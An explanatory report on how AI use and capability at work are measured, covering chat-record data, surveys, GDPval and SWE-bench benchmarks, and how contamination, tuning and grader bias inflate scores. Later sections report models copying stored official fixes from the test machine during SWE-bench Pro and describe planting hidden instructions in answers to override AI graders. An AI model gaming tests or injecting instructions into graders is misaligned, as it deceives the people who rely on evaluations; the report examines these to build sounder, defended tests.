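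Much of the problem seems to come from matching conversations to tasks. An O\*NET task usually combines a basic activity with a purpose, such as writing in order to settle a claim. The text of the adjuster's conversation clearly shows editing but may not show its purpose, so the classifier tends to assign a generic label. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were labeled "edit written materials or documents", although only 2.4% of workers are in occupations where O\*NET lists that activity. Most people who edit at work do it as part of something else, such as preparing a report.

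These generic labels also make AI use look more concentrated than it is. The ten most common tasks account for 46% to 61% of use in the chat data and 22% in the survey. An agency that used the chat figures to score occupations would give too much weight to the few jobs with "editing" on their task lists and miss some of the use in jobs like claims adjusting.

Bick and colleagues suggest using chat data to track basic activities instead. That seems sensible, since writing was the most common activity in earlier rounds of the survey and in OpenAI's records.

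Their survey also found that adoption is "widespread but shallow". People use AI in many occupations and for many tasks, but in most of them fewer than half of workers do. This is hard to see in observed exposure, which counts a task once its use passes a threshold. A ministry that saw a high score for programmers might assume the whole profession had changed how it works, when many programmers doing the same tasks may hardly use AI.

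Older exposure ratings explain between 5% and 53% of the differences in AI adoption between occupations, depending on the index. Clerical workers use AI less than their high ratings would suggest, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Some occupations with low ratings and a lot of autonomy use it more than theirs would suggest. Clerks whose employers don't yet allow them to use AI may therefore be the people best placed to benefit from training.

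The survey also has limits. Workers may forget that they used AI, or may not notice it inside other software. The survey counts users, not how often they use AI, so someone who uses it for a task once a month could count as much as someone who uses it all day. It also misses tasks outside the ten it shows. But it is much better than chat records for measuring how many workers use AI, because it includes people who don't use it.

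### Whose work do the records describe?

Records from an AI product cover only the people who use it, even if every conversation is classified perfectly. According to Yin and Ogut, computer and mathematical occupations account for 3.4% of American employment but 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those from its business customers. Food preparation jobs account for 8.8% of employment but 0.7% of conversations. More conversations from the same users would make these figures more precise but no more representative.

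To test how much the choice of data matters, Yin and Ogut rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's exposure score with ten sets of conversations from Claude and Copilot, then used each version in the same analysis of employment. The size of the estimated effect varied by a factor of 1.9, and switching from Claude's consumer data to its business data reversed the direction of the effect. When they reweighted the scores to match the workforce, the estimate based on Claude shrank by 93% and the one based on Copilot by 42%.

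The choice of data could also change where public money goes. If a hypothetical $10 billion retraining programme ranked occupations by platform use, 39% of the money would go to occupations that a workforce-weighted ranking doesn't identify as exposed.

Reweighting may overcorrect. Programmers are over-represented on Claude partly because of who Anthropic's customers are, but probably also because AI is especially useful for programming. Dividing by programmers' share of conversations reduces both effects. Yin and Ogut treat the original and reweighted results as two ends of a range, which is safer than choosing one.

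Reweighting also can't show who is typing. A question about diet might come from a dietitian or from someone who wants to lose weight. Managers made up 23% of the people in Anthropic's linked survey, but management tasks made up 4% of sessions. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for other kinds of work. If so, a government would learn very little about how managers use AI from figures on "management" conversations.

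### Tasks that leave no record

The tasks people use AI for most aren't necessarily the ones that matter most to their jobs. In November 2026, Anthropic published a study of 207,049 sessions related to scientific research. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* reports that data analysis made up 33.7% of ordinary Claude sessions and 48.1% of Claude Code sessions, compared with an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time. But scientists rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results.

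A conversation may also be just an experiment. Lee and colleagues point out that a prompt takes little effort, so a curious person and someone who relies on AI every day could leave the same record. They instead compared O\*NET's tasks with about 888,000 files that people had written to tell AI agents how to carry out particular jobs. Writing such a file suggests that a person really intends to delegate the work. But the files come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and most people who post there are technically skilled early adopters. Firms are also unlikely to publish the instructions they use to automate their own work, such as handling claims.

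Tasks missing from the records are the hardest to interpret. Eloundou and colleagues rated authorising drug refills as fully exposed to AI, but Massenkoff and McCrory found no sign of people using Claude for it. The law may require a person to do it, or clinics may use specialised software from another company. The task could also have fallen below the cut-off, or perhaps nobody has tried using Claude for it. A health ministry would draw a different conclusion from each explanation, and would have to ask the clinics or test the models to find out which was right.

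## Does a high score mean that AI can do the job?

A high score means that AI did well on the tested tasks under test conditions. To hand over a whole job, an employer also needs AI to do the untested tasks, coordinate all the tasks over a working week, handle ordinary office conditions and get things right nearly every time. There is less evidence that AI can do this than the scores suggest. But some faults in tests make AI look worse than it is, and even a flawed test can show how fast AI is improving.

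### How much of an occupation a test touches

Patwardhan and colleagues counted 1,470 O\*NET tasks in GDPval's 44 occupations and found that the benchmark's 220 public tasks involve 208 of them, or 14%. That is about five of the 33 tasks in the average occupation.

Suppose a model can do 20 of an occupation's 33 tasks. If testers picked five of the 33 at random, the model would get a perfect score about one time in 15, even though it could not do 13 of the tasks.

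GDPval's tasks are also not a random sample, because the benchmark leaves out physical work, communication between people, and tasks that need personal data, a firm's own software or a lot of unwritten know-how. For example, it would not include an insurance adjuster inspecting a damaged roof or arguing with a builder over an estimate. AI is probably worse at many of the excluded tasks, so its success on the tested tasks likely overstates how well it would do on the rest.

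Coverage looks much better when measured in broader units. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped 43 AI agent benchmarks, containing 72,342 tasks in total, onto O\*NET. GDPval had the broadest coverage of the 43. The table combines the paper's figure for job families with OpenAI's own counts.

| Unit | Reached by GDPval's public tasks | Total | Share |
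|---|---|---|---|
| Skills | 25 | 35 | 71% |
| Work activities | 26 | 41 | 63% |
| Job families | 11 | 23 | 48% |
| Tasks in the 44 occupations | 208 | 1,470 | 14% |

A whole job family seems to count as covered if a test includes just one of its tasks. A ministry therefore learns little about any particular job from reading that a test "covers most work activities".

Computer and mathematical work accounts for 7.6% of American employment, but most of the 43 benchmarks concentrate on it, mainly on programming. Management gets 1.4% of the test examples, architecture and engineering 0.7%, and legal work 0.3%, although Wang and colleagues classed at least 70% of the work in each of these fields as digital. Low-paid personal care also gets little attention. Test designers favour tasks that involve getting information and working with computers, and largely leave out dealing with other people,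 which is part of most jobs.

Wang and colleagues say this is because tests are easiest to build from work with clear instructions and answers that a computer can check. An AI model did the mapping, and it agreed with two human checkers about 90% of the time on a sample, so mapping errors can't explain gaps this large.

Some everyday uses of AI also lack a good test. *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities* (Miller and Tang, 2025) identifies six common uses, including summarising, reviewing work and structuring data, and finds suitable benchmarks for only four.

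### What the score checks

Even on a task that a benchmark includes, the score may cover only part of the work. Hua, Na and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work*, propose that every benchmark of this kind come with a one-page record of four things:

- the work activity that the task represents
- the setting, including the materials, tools and role the AI gets and the point in the workflow where it starts
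- the work product that the next person or system needs
- the part of that product that the score checks

The team described activities by sorting 12,464 O\*NET task statements into 18 types of work that recur across occupations. The statements come from occupations that need medium to extensive preparation, so the list leaves out much low-skilled work. The table shows how many statements fall under each activity and what benchmarks commonly test instead.

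| Activity | O\*NET statements | Common stand-ins in benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis | 1,732 | Finding or summarising documents |
| Administration | 1,517 | Filling in forms, tracking status |
| Design | 992 | Writing plans or specifications |
| Inspection | 963 | Classifying, scoring against a checklist |
| Troubleshooting | 902 | Reading error logs, repairing a system |
| Record-keeping | 882 | Extracting data, updating a database |
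| Teaching | 814 | Explaining, giving feedback |
| Carrying out procedures | 735 | Following a policy or checklist |
| Representing a client or organisation | 615 | Role-played conversation |
| Coordination | 603 | Scheduling, assigning tasks |
| Creative production | 543 | Writing advertising copy, making slides |
| Fabrication | 505 | Writing instructions, checking plans |
| Appraisal | 453 | Scoring with a rubric, choosing the better item |
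| Advising | 403 | Chat replies, recommendations |
| Investigation | 377 | Building timelines, finding evidence |
| Emergency response | 212 | Sorting cases by urgency, deciding when to escalate |
| Self-study | 186 | Learning plans, self-assessment |
| Rule enforcement | 30 | Classifying violations, escalating them |

The counts show how often an activity appears in O\*NET's lists, not how many people do it or for how long. The right-hand column is more useful to a government. A model that finds the correct documents has done part of an analyst's work, but the analyst also has to reach a conclusion that the documents support.

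Hua and colleagues then compare what the work product needs with what the score covers. If the score leaves out something that the task instructions or the benchmark's own claims require, they call the omission an evaluation gap, and the testers should add a check or claim less. If only the wider workplace requires the missing element, they call the omission a scope boundary. The score is still valid for what the benchmark claims, but nobody should use it to support broader claims.

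One GDPval task shows both a scope boundary and an evaluation gap. The AI acts as a federal grant manager and creates a tool for assessing how risky applicants are. In a real agency, somebody would also approve the tool and file it, but GDPval doesn't claim to test those steps, so they are outside its scope. The instructions also say that the tool must work for every type of applicant, and the task's public rubric, worth 54 points, doesn't check this. This is an evaluation gap for anyone who uses the rubric, though experts who compare whole deliverables could still notice if the tool didn't work for some types of applicant.

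The gaps are wider in tests with automatic scoring. OfficeQA Pro asks questions about old US Treasury bulletins, such as how defence spending in 1940 and 1953 compares after adjusting for inflation. It claims to test reasoning based on documents, but it scores only the final number, so a model that remembered the answer or reached it by luck would get full marks.

In a task from APEX-SWE, a software benchmark, the AI must write a script that uploads a list of users to cloud storage. Hua and colleagues wrote three faulty scripts. One uploaded five made-up users, one uploaded only the first row, and one scrambled every email address. All three passed all six tests. They all failed when the team added one check that compared the uploaded rows with the original list.

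They then examined the tests for all 25 public tasks of this type and found that a deliverable with altered data could pass in 13 of them. This happened mainly in tasks that produce many records at once. In one, a script could upload an empty archive of support tickets, report that it had archived none, and pass all 14 tests.

The audit shows what could pass, not what models submitted, so the published scores may be roughly right. It also covers only one part of one benchmark, and the team looked at just one task each from GDPval and OfficeQA Pro. Still, an insurer or a benefits office would worry about a wrong record in the right format, and for about half of these tasks the score can't rule out that error.

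### From tasks to a working week

A job also involves doing tasks in sequence. Wang and colleagues measured a task's complexity by the number of distinct steps in it, and an agent's autonomy by the most complex tasks it completes at a chosen success rate. For example, an agent might manage six-step tasks if a firm accepts a 60% success rate, but only two-step tasks if the firm requires 95%.

Agents succeeded much less often on tasks with more steps, even in software engineering, where they do best. They were better at self-contained work than at finding information or coordinating with others. The mapping dates from March 2026 and used existing records of agents' attempts, so today's agents would probably manage longer tasks. Outside computing, business and office work, the benchmarks had few tasks of more than six steps, so there was little evidence of how well agents handle longer tasks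 in other fields.

Companies already split jobs between AI and workers. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes an August 2024 trial at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, with 647 customer service workers and 680,676 chats. The AI handled only chats of an eligible type, supervised by workers, who handled all other chats themselves. A high success rate on the eligible chats would show that AI can do part of the job, but workers would still have to handle the other chats and take on the new task of supervising the AI.

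Giving people AI doesn't necessarily change the rest of their work. Frontier's *The Future of Work in the AI Era* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 7,137 office workers in 66 organisations. Active users of an AI assistant spent about two hours less on email each week, about 5% of a 40-hour week, but the researchers detected no broader shift in how people divided their time between tasks.

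Larger gains may require firms to redesign jobs. In November 2026, Wilmers, Massenkoff and McCrory of Anthropic published *Working with AI* (which shares its title with Microsoft's earlier study), based on interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said that the most valuable uses often involved reorganising roles and workplaces around AI. Their companies are Anthropic's customers, so they are probably more enthusiastic than most. But if they are right, an occupation's current list of tasks is a poor guide to what a firm can do with AI, because the firm may change those tasks.

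### What trials find when people use AI

Benchmarks usually test AI alone, while most field trials compare people who have AI with people who don't. The gains in trials look small next to benchmark scores, partly because the two measure time differently.

When OpenAI announced GDPval, it claimed that models were roughly 100 times faster than experts. Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, calls this the "stopwatch view" of time saved. On the alternative "ledger view", the saving is the difference in time between the whole workflow with AI and the whole workflow without it, each followed until somebody uses the result. Suppose an adjuster spends two minutes on a letter with AI instead of 20 without it. The saving is 18 minutes on the stopwatch view. If a colleague later spends half an hour correcting the amount, the firm has lost 12 minutes on the ledger view.

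A measure can also err in the other direction by counting the same work twice. Lijo found that one metric in Lijo's own earlier proposal counted the work of redoing bad drafts separately, even though the recorded times already included it.

Customer service offers some of the best evidence, because firms record every case. Frontier reports that, among 5,172 support agents, AI assistance raised the number of issues resolved per hour by 15% on average, mostly through gains by less experienced staff. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) describes another trial, at Alibaba, in which agents with AI replied faster and customers had to type less. AI seemed to affect customers' experience more than whether their problems got solved. A benchmark that graded only the replies would not measure that difference.

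Who gains from AI also varies. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) reviews some trials in which less experienced people gained most and others in which more experienced people did. In an online experiment with 1,174 adults, *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) found that AI improved everybody's performance on a business problem and people with less education gained the most. When participants later worked without AI, heavy users did much better only if they had also put sustained effort into the first task. A training ministry needs to know this because people have to take over when AI fails, and testing AI alone would not reveal it.

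METR, a research organisation that tests AI, let experienced software developers choose their own tasks and then decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. In early 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI. In a second trial, begun in August 2025, ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI and 47 new ones took 4% less (METR, 2026). The margins of error are wide enough that AI could have slowed down either group.

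These later results are probably too low, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had withheld some tasks from the trial to avoid doing them without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it, which are the tasks where the measured gain would be largest.

Taken at face value, METR's second trial implies that developers worked 1.04 to 1.22 times as fast with AI. The support agents worked 1.15 times as fast. GDPval's cost model, which includes the time spent on review and rework, gave a speed-up of 1.12 times for GPT-5. These are different kinds of work, so the agreement may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a benchmark can give a sensible estimate once it counts the human time. At a win rate of 85%, the cost model gives a speed-up of 2.3 times, but none of these trials tested AI that good. METR's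 data end by early 2026 and one of the Alibaba trials took place in 2024, so small gains in past trials are weak evidence about what current models can do.

Data from office software can be more recent and cover far more people, but they are harder to interpret. *Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) found that people at several large companies who used AI more than 100 times in 20 weeks performed 21.2% more actions in programs such as Word. These people were not randomly assigned to use AI, and more actions don't necessarily mean more finished work.

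### Right nearly every time

An average score is little help in deciding whether an employer can stop checking an AI's work. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants.

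The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required the models to be consistently right across repeated tries and variants of the questions, their average fell to 86%. Each model could solve every family of questions at least some of the time, so the problem was inconsistency rather than a lack of ability.

Cheaper models did far worse. The least consistent model solved nearly all the families at least once but only 18.6% of them consistently. Firms often choose cheaper models for routine work, so a regulator shouldn't assume that the model a firm uses is as reliable as the best one.

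The team looked for weaknesses by keeping an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries, so these failure rates are higher than those for easy questions in general. But the questions need only one reply, whereas an agent at work takes many steps and has more chances to go wrong.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with pictures than with text. This is partly good news for employers, because if failures cluster in a recognisable kind of task, such as reading photographs of a damaged car, a firm can give those tasks to a person and let AI handle the rest. Someone would have to check all of the AI's work if the failures were scattered at random.

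It takes a lot of testing to show that a model's work doesn't need checking. A model that fails 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of completing 299 tasks without a mistake, so testers need roughly 300 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1%. They need about 3,000 to be equally confident that it is below 0.1%. GDPval's public set has only 220 tasks. If an expert took an hour to check each result, at OpenAI's minimum pay of $40 an hour, 3,000 checks would cost $120,000 for one model on one kind of work.

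### Who the AI is up against

Whether AI matches professionals depends on which professionals it is compared with. For GDPval, OpenAI chose experts with records of promotion, recognition and management responsibility. Their former employers include Goldman Sachs, the BBC and the US Department of Defense. OpenAI also paid them well for the project. A model that ties with them probably does better than a typical worker on the same task, so GDPval may understate how AI compares with the workforce as a whole.

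The cost figures use a different baseline. Patwardhan and colleagues multiplied the experts' hours by the median wage in each occupation, which gives an average of $361 a task for the expert and $86 for reviewing the AI's work. They acknowledge that people this experienced cost more, so the calculation in effect compares AI with someone who produces top-quality work for average pay. The hours may also be off, because the experts reported their own times and people can misjudge how long a job took, although other reviewers checked the reported times.

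In many offices, a colleague or manager would read a report before it went out, but GDPval's cost model includes time for checking only the AI's work, not the human's. This makes AI look relatively slow. Reviewers also went over every GDPval task at least three times before the test. If they had the experts correct their deliverables too, the AI was competing with work more polished than most offices produce.

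A win rate doesn't show how often the human work would have been unacceptable. A regulator deciding whether to let AI refuse insurance claims needs that figure to compare the AI's mistakes with those of the people who would otherwise decide. *InsClaimBench* is more helpful because it also scored human experts, who matched the reference decision about 97% of the time.

### When scores are too low

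Weak instructions can make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-5 was already able to look at its own pages before submitting them, but it did so in only 15% of attempts. With OpenAI's improved instructions, it did so in 97%, and the share of its PowerPoint files with glaring formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%. An agency that tests models with basic instructions could report that AI can't do work that a competent firm already uses it for.

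Most tests also give the model only one chance, while a real user can point out a mistake and ask for a correction. Faults in scoring can also lower a model's score. Hua and colleagues cite research that found badly designed tasks or scoring can make agents look up to 100% better or worse, in relative terms, than they are.

The criticism that GDPval's instructions are unusually tidy may be overdone. Experts in the occupations judged that 89% of the public tasks were specified about as clearly as real work, 8% were too vague and 3% were too detailed. This suggests that professionals often get clear requests, though it doesn't show whether AI could have found the right files itself.

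A test can also misstate AI's level of ability but still measure its progress accurately. If a benchmark always overstates AI's success rate by 20 percentage points, a rise in the score from 50% to 70% reflects a real rise from 30% to 50%. But the trend becomes misleading if the error changes over time, for instance because models improve at writing reports but not at running meetings, or because developers tune them to the test. A government can guard against the first problem by reporting different kinds of work separately, so that progress on documents isn't mistaken for progress on all tasks.

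Trials are likely to get harder to run as AI improves, because they need people who will work without it. METR cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour for its second trial, which probably put off some developers, but it attributes the refusals mainly to how much developers now expect from AI. It is considering shorter trials with higher pay, and trials in which each developer uses AI for every task or for none. The second design would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but even more of them might refuse to take part. METR is also still building tests of AI working alone, which don't need people to work without it.

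## How can leaked tasks and tuned models inflate scores?

A model's score on a test can rise without the model getting better at the work. Suppose a government tests models on 200 insurance claim letters, and an AI grader marks them. The score could mislead the government in four main ways:

- The letters and good answers to them are online, and the model learned from them in training. Researchers call this contamination.
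- The developer trains the model on thousands of similar letters, or tells it which layout the graders like.
- The model wins marks from the grader without writing a better letter, for example by padding it or adding a hidden instruction to award full marks.
- The developer runs the test in ten different ways and publishes only the best result.

A developer can do most of these things without meaning to cheat. Training data come from huge collections of web pages, and trying out settings is ordinary engineering. Practice on similar letters may also make the model better at writing them. Gaming means raising a score without raising the ability it is supposed to measure, and it can be hard to distinguish from real improvement.

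### A test that models had already seen

The best-documented case is SWE-bench Verified, a programming test that OpenAI released in August 2024. Its 500 tasks come from problems people reported in 12 open-source software projects. The model gets the report and the project's code, and has to write a fix. Automatic tests that the model can't see then check whether the fix works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes the audit that led the company to abandon the benchmark in February 2026. OpenAI took 138 tasks that an older model, o3, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six experienced engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5%, the automatic tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. For example, one test required a function called "get_annotation", a name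 not given in the task, so a working fix that used another name would fail. In a further 18.8%, the tests checked for features that weren't specified in the task.

These faults make scores too low. They affect about 82 tasks, or 16% of the test, so a model that wrote a correct fix every time but couldn't guess the hidden details would score about 84%. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* now labels the test "Flawed", but gives an earlier estimate that only 5% to 10% of the tasks had errors.

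Contamination inflates scores, especially on faulty tasks, because a model that has memorized the original fix can supply details missing from the task description. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a setting called "edit_only", which the description didn't clearly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that a later version of the software had added this setting. The 31 tasks are worth 6.2 percentage points, slightly more than the best score had gained in the previous six months, though memorization may not explain all 31 solutions.

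OpenAI also had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, over 15 turns about each task. GPT-5 had the answers, so another model checked that it hadn't revealed too much. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem for some tasks. Google's Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a fix, including the line numbers, when given only the task's ID. OpenAI published examples rather than a count, so nobody can use the audit to subtract the effect of contamination from a published score.

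### Answers left on the test machine

OpenAI recommended a newer test, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, the best pass rate on the test's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, and about 30% of the tasks were broken. Another audit, *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, judged 15% to 24% of the tasks unsolvable.

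Some models also found the answers during the test, because the test machine held the project's full history, including the official fix. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the company Datacurve caught Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 cheating in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed. Looking up an existing fix is sensible in an office, but it isn't evidence that a model could fix a new bug.

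Datacurve makes a competing test, DeepSWE, so it has an interest in finding faults. But Artificial Analysis had also seen models copy stored solutions, and it replaced SWE-bench Pro with DeepSWE in its coding index, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*. After the switch, GPT-5.5 rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Claude Opus 4.8.

### GDPval's 220 public tasks

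OpenAI released the requests and reference files for GDPval's public tasks. The documentation for EvalScope, a software package for testing models, also refers to public rubrics and reference deliverables. A model trained on all of this would have seen the question, a good answer and the marking criteria.

Researchers already train AI on GDPval tasks. *ARCANE* (2025) used 175 of them for training and 44 for evaluation. This is legitimate research, but if a company trained a commercial model on the same tasks, the model's GDPval score would be poor evidence of how well it handles new work.

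Memorization probably helps less on GDPval than on a coding test, because a model can't win a comparison by recalling the name of one function. But a model trained on the expert's report can reproduce the expert's choice of issues to cover, and choosing them is a large part of the work.

When OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified, it described GDPval as less exposed to leaks because experts write the tasks privately. That is a good reason to think the 1,100 tasks OpenAI has kept secret are less exposed, but OpenAI's main published results use the 220 public tasks.

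### When practice is real improvement

Better instructions helped raise GPT-5's win rate on GDPval by 5 points. Patwardhan and colleagues publish the instructions, which are mostly about formatting. GPT-5 had to turn every page into an image, check for cut-off or overlapping text, and fix it before submitting. Any client would benefit from these checks, but other instructions were more specific to the test. GPT-5 had to keep its covering message to four sentences and leave out links to its files, because the graders' interface didn't support links.

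The gain is real for a firm that gives GPT-5 similar instructions or buys a product with them built in. It doesn't mean GPT-5 learned more about law or nursing. It also doesn't justify ranking GPT-5 above another model unless that model gets equally careful instructions.

Training is harder to judge because it changes the model itself. In *GraphForge*, Su, Wang and colleagues (2026) built practice tasks from O\*NET's occupations and work activities, which GDPval also draws on. They had a stronger model complete the tasks, then trained a smaller one, Qwen3.6-27B, on 2,169 of the results. The smaller model's rating on GDPval's public tasks rose by 66 points, which on the usual Elo scale means it would beat the original version about 59% of the time.

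The model seems to have learned more than GDPval's format. Its rating rose by 63 points when the team used a different scaffold. It also improved from 56.0 to 63.7 on a test of searching through many office files, and from 10.3 to 24.0 on a spreadsheet test. But all three tests consist of well-defined computer work, so the results don't show whether the model would handle a vague request from a manager any better.

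A gain is more likely to reflect real ability if it persists when the tasks, graders and settings change. A ministry could check this by adding secret tasks that require the same skills in a different format. For example, if a model has become better at analysing budgets, it should do better whether it is presenting a budget in a slide deck or answering a colleague's questions about one.

### What AI graders reward

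AI graders tend to favour their own work. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from American doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers without being told which model wrote which. All eight favoured their own answers, placing them on average 1.22 positions higher than the other seven models did. Better answers can't explain this gap, because the team compared different rankings of the same answer.

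AI graders can favour their own work even when the marking criteria are clear. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested AI graders on yes-or-no criteria that a computer could check. When work failed a criterion, some graders were more than 50% more likely to pass it by mistake if the work was their own. Graders also tended to favour other models from the same family. On a medical test with more subjective criteria, the bias changed scores by up to 10 points and affected criteria about communication more than those about accuracy.

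A few graders were harder on their own work than on other models' work, so an agency can't correct for the bias by subtracting a fixed amount. The bias was also much stronger when graders compared two pieces of work directly, as GDPval-AA's AI judges do, than when they used a rubric.

Length and style can influence AI graders too. Ansari and colleagues cite an experiment in which long medical answers still got high scores after researchers paired them with unrelated questions. They also cite evidence that AI graders rate predictable text higher than people do. A smooth, conventional report might therefore outscore a plainer one with better analysis. Rubrics can make this worse. According to Hua and colleagues, the public rubric for GDPval's grant-manager task covers formatting, headings, length, topics and citations, and a model could meet all of these criteria with a tool that assesses risk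 poorly.

A model could also include instructions to the grader in its answer. In *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP* (2026), researchers added instructions to students' essays to override the AI grader's own. The grader had no protection against such text, and scores rose by an average of 6.43 points out of 27, and by as much as 16.

A better-designed grader can resist most of these tricks. The grader in *Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (2026) rejected over 90% of manipulative or empty answers. But it sometimes accepted the single word "solution", because it filled in the missing reasoning from the reference answer. Both experiments used students' written answers. A spreadsheet or slide deck has more places to hide text, such as a hidden sheet or the speaker's notes, so graders of work products may need stronger protection.

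### Choosing which result to publish

A model's score varies by chance from run to run, so a developer can raise its published score by running a test several times and publishing only the best result. If the standard deviation between runs is 2 points, the best of ten runs will typically be about 3 points above the model's average.

Choosing the settings can make a bigger difference. In Su and colleagues' results on GDPval's public tasks, the model GLM-5.3 scored 1667 with one scaffold and 1544 with another. Claude Opus 5 was 55 points ahead of Qwen3.8-Max with the first scaffold but 18 points behind with the second. The 18-point gap may be due to chance, but each developer could truthfully publish a table with its own model ahead of the other's.

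Developers also leave out tasks. Epoch AI notes that the published results for GPT-5 used 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 tasks, and those for Claude Sonnet 3.7 used 489. Epoch AI leaves out 16 tasks that don't run reliably on its system, and calculates that this would change one model's score by only 0.1 points. The effect could be larger in principle. If a model scored 75% on 477 tasks but would have failed the other 23, it would score 71.6% on the full test.

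A GDPval score may not use GDPval's usual measure. *Scaling Verifiable Environments for Long-horizon Work Agents* (2026) leaves out 19 tasks that involve media such as audio and video, and reports rubric scores instead of the share of wins and ties. The paper discloses both changes, but anyone who put its figures beside OpenAI's would be comparing different things.

The simplest protection is to fix the tasks, settings and number of runs in advance and publish every result. An agency can require this for its own tests, but it has less control over a company that runs 20 benchmarks and reports only the ten where its model did best.

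### When the developer sets the exam

OpenAI wrote GDPval, recruited the graders, ran the test on its own and competitors' models, and published the results. It doesn't seem to have rigged the test, since a competitor's model came first. But a conflict of interest can also affect smaller choices. OpenAI used its own models to screen the tasks for faults, and reported the effect of tuned instructions only for GPT-5. The models also worked under different conditions. OpenAI tested Claude through Anthropic's ordinary user interface so that Claude could use its newest file-creation feature, while OpenAI's own models had web search and a long list of preinstalled software.

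Outsiders also cannot easily confirm that the 1,100 secret tasks stay out of OpenAI's training data. The company may keep them strictly separate, but a government that relied on the scores would have to take its word for it.

A developer may also have an interest in when a test is retired. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 scored 31 points on SWE-bench Pro in Artificial Analysis's coding index, compared with 64 to 84 on the other tests. OpenAI later withdrew its support for SWE-bench Pro. It published detailed evidence of the test's faults, and others found similar ones, so the decision looks right. Still, it would be better if someone without a model on the leaderboard decided when to retire a test.

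### What the defences cost

Keeping tasks secret is the most direct defence against contamination. Sun and colleagues publish 150 of the 1,490 tasks in Agents' Last Exam, about 10%. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a spreadsheet test, publishes 3 of its 70 tasks. But when tasks are secret, fewer people can spot mistakes in them. OpenAI and others found SWE-bench Pro's broken tasks because they could read them, so an agency with a secret test would need to pay outside experts to look for similar faults.

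Secret tasks may leak eventually, so testers also need new ones. Sun and colleagues plan to move private tasks into the public set over time and retire old public ones. The work in an average public GDPval task is worth $398 at median wages, so replacing all 220 would take about $88,000 of experts' time, before any reviews. *GDPevo* (2026) generates business tasks automatically, which makes replacing them much quicker. But automatically generated tasks may be less realistic, and any new set may be easier or harder than the last.

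Testers who have both public and secret tasks can compare a model's scores on the two. If it gets 80% on the public tasks and 65% on equally difficult secret ones, contamination or tuning is a likely cause. To check that the public tasks aren't easier, testers can run a model that predates their publication and see whether it has the same gap.

This comparison can detect only fairly large effects. Agents' Last Exam has 1,017 private tasks ready for use. For a model that scores about 24%, the gap between its public and private scores would have to exceed 7 points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

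Another defence is to mark the public tasks. GDP.xlsx puts a unique string of characters, called a canary, in a file beside each task. Developers can search their training data for the string and remove the task, and a model that can recite the string has almost certainly seen the file. This method relies on developers' cooperation, and it fails if someone copies the task without the extra file. Questioning a model, as OpenAI did, can show that it remembers a task but can't prove that it doesn't.

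Using several AI graders reduces self-preference. In Pombal and colleagues' tests, a majority vote of five graders from different families was less biased than its members and at least as accurate, but some bias remained. Five graders also cost more than one, and they may all give long answers higher scores. An agency would still need human experts to mark a random sample of the work to check whether the AI graders' standards are moving away from the experts'.

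When an independent group runs a test, the developer doesn't choose the settings. Epoch AI cuts off internet access during SWE-bench Verified and deletes the part of each project's history that contains the fix. The Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes similar precautions but warns that more powerful models may find other loopholes.

Independent testers also have to keep their own set-up current. When Epoch AI improved its scaffold in February 2026, scores rose significantly, so it retested key models and removed the older results from its main chart. An agency would need money to retest models as well as to test new ones.

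### Secret tasks on a company's servers

Independent testing can leak secret tasks. Many leading models run only on servers that the developer controls, so testers have to send every request and file there. The developer could identify the test from the tester's account or from a burst of unusual requests. If it keeps the data, it could train its next model on the tasks. OpenAI took this risk with GDPval when it ran Claude through Anthropic's interface, which sent the tasks to a competitor.

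An agency can leak even more by using AI graders, because a grader may need the rubric and a reference answer as well as the task. If the agency uses graders from three companies and runs them on those companies' servers, it gives each company everything needed to prepare a model for the next round.

An agency can avoid this with open-weight models, which it can download and run on its own computers. For other models, it could ask the developer to promise not to keep the data or train on it, but would have trouble checking that the developer kept its promise. It would be safer to run the model on isolated machines whose data the developer can't read, if the developer agreed to put its model there.

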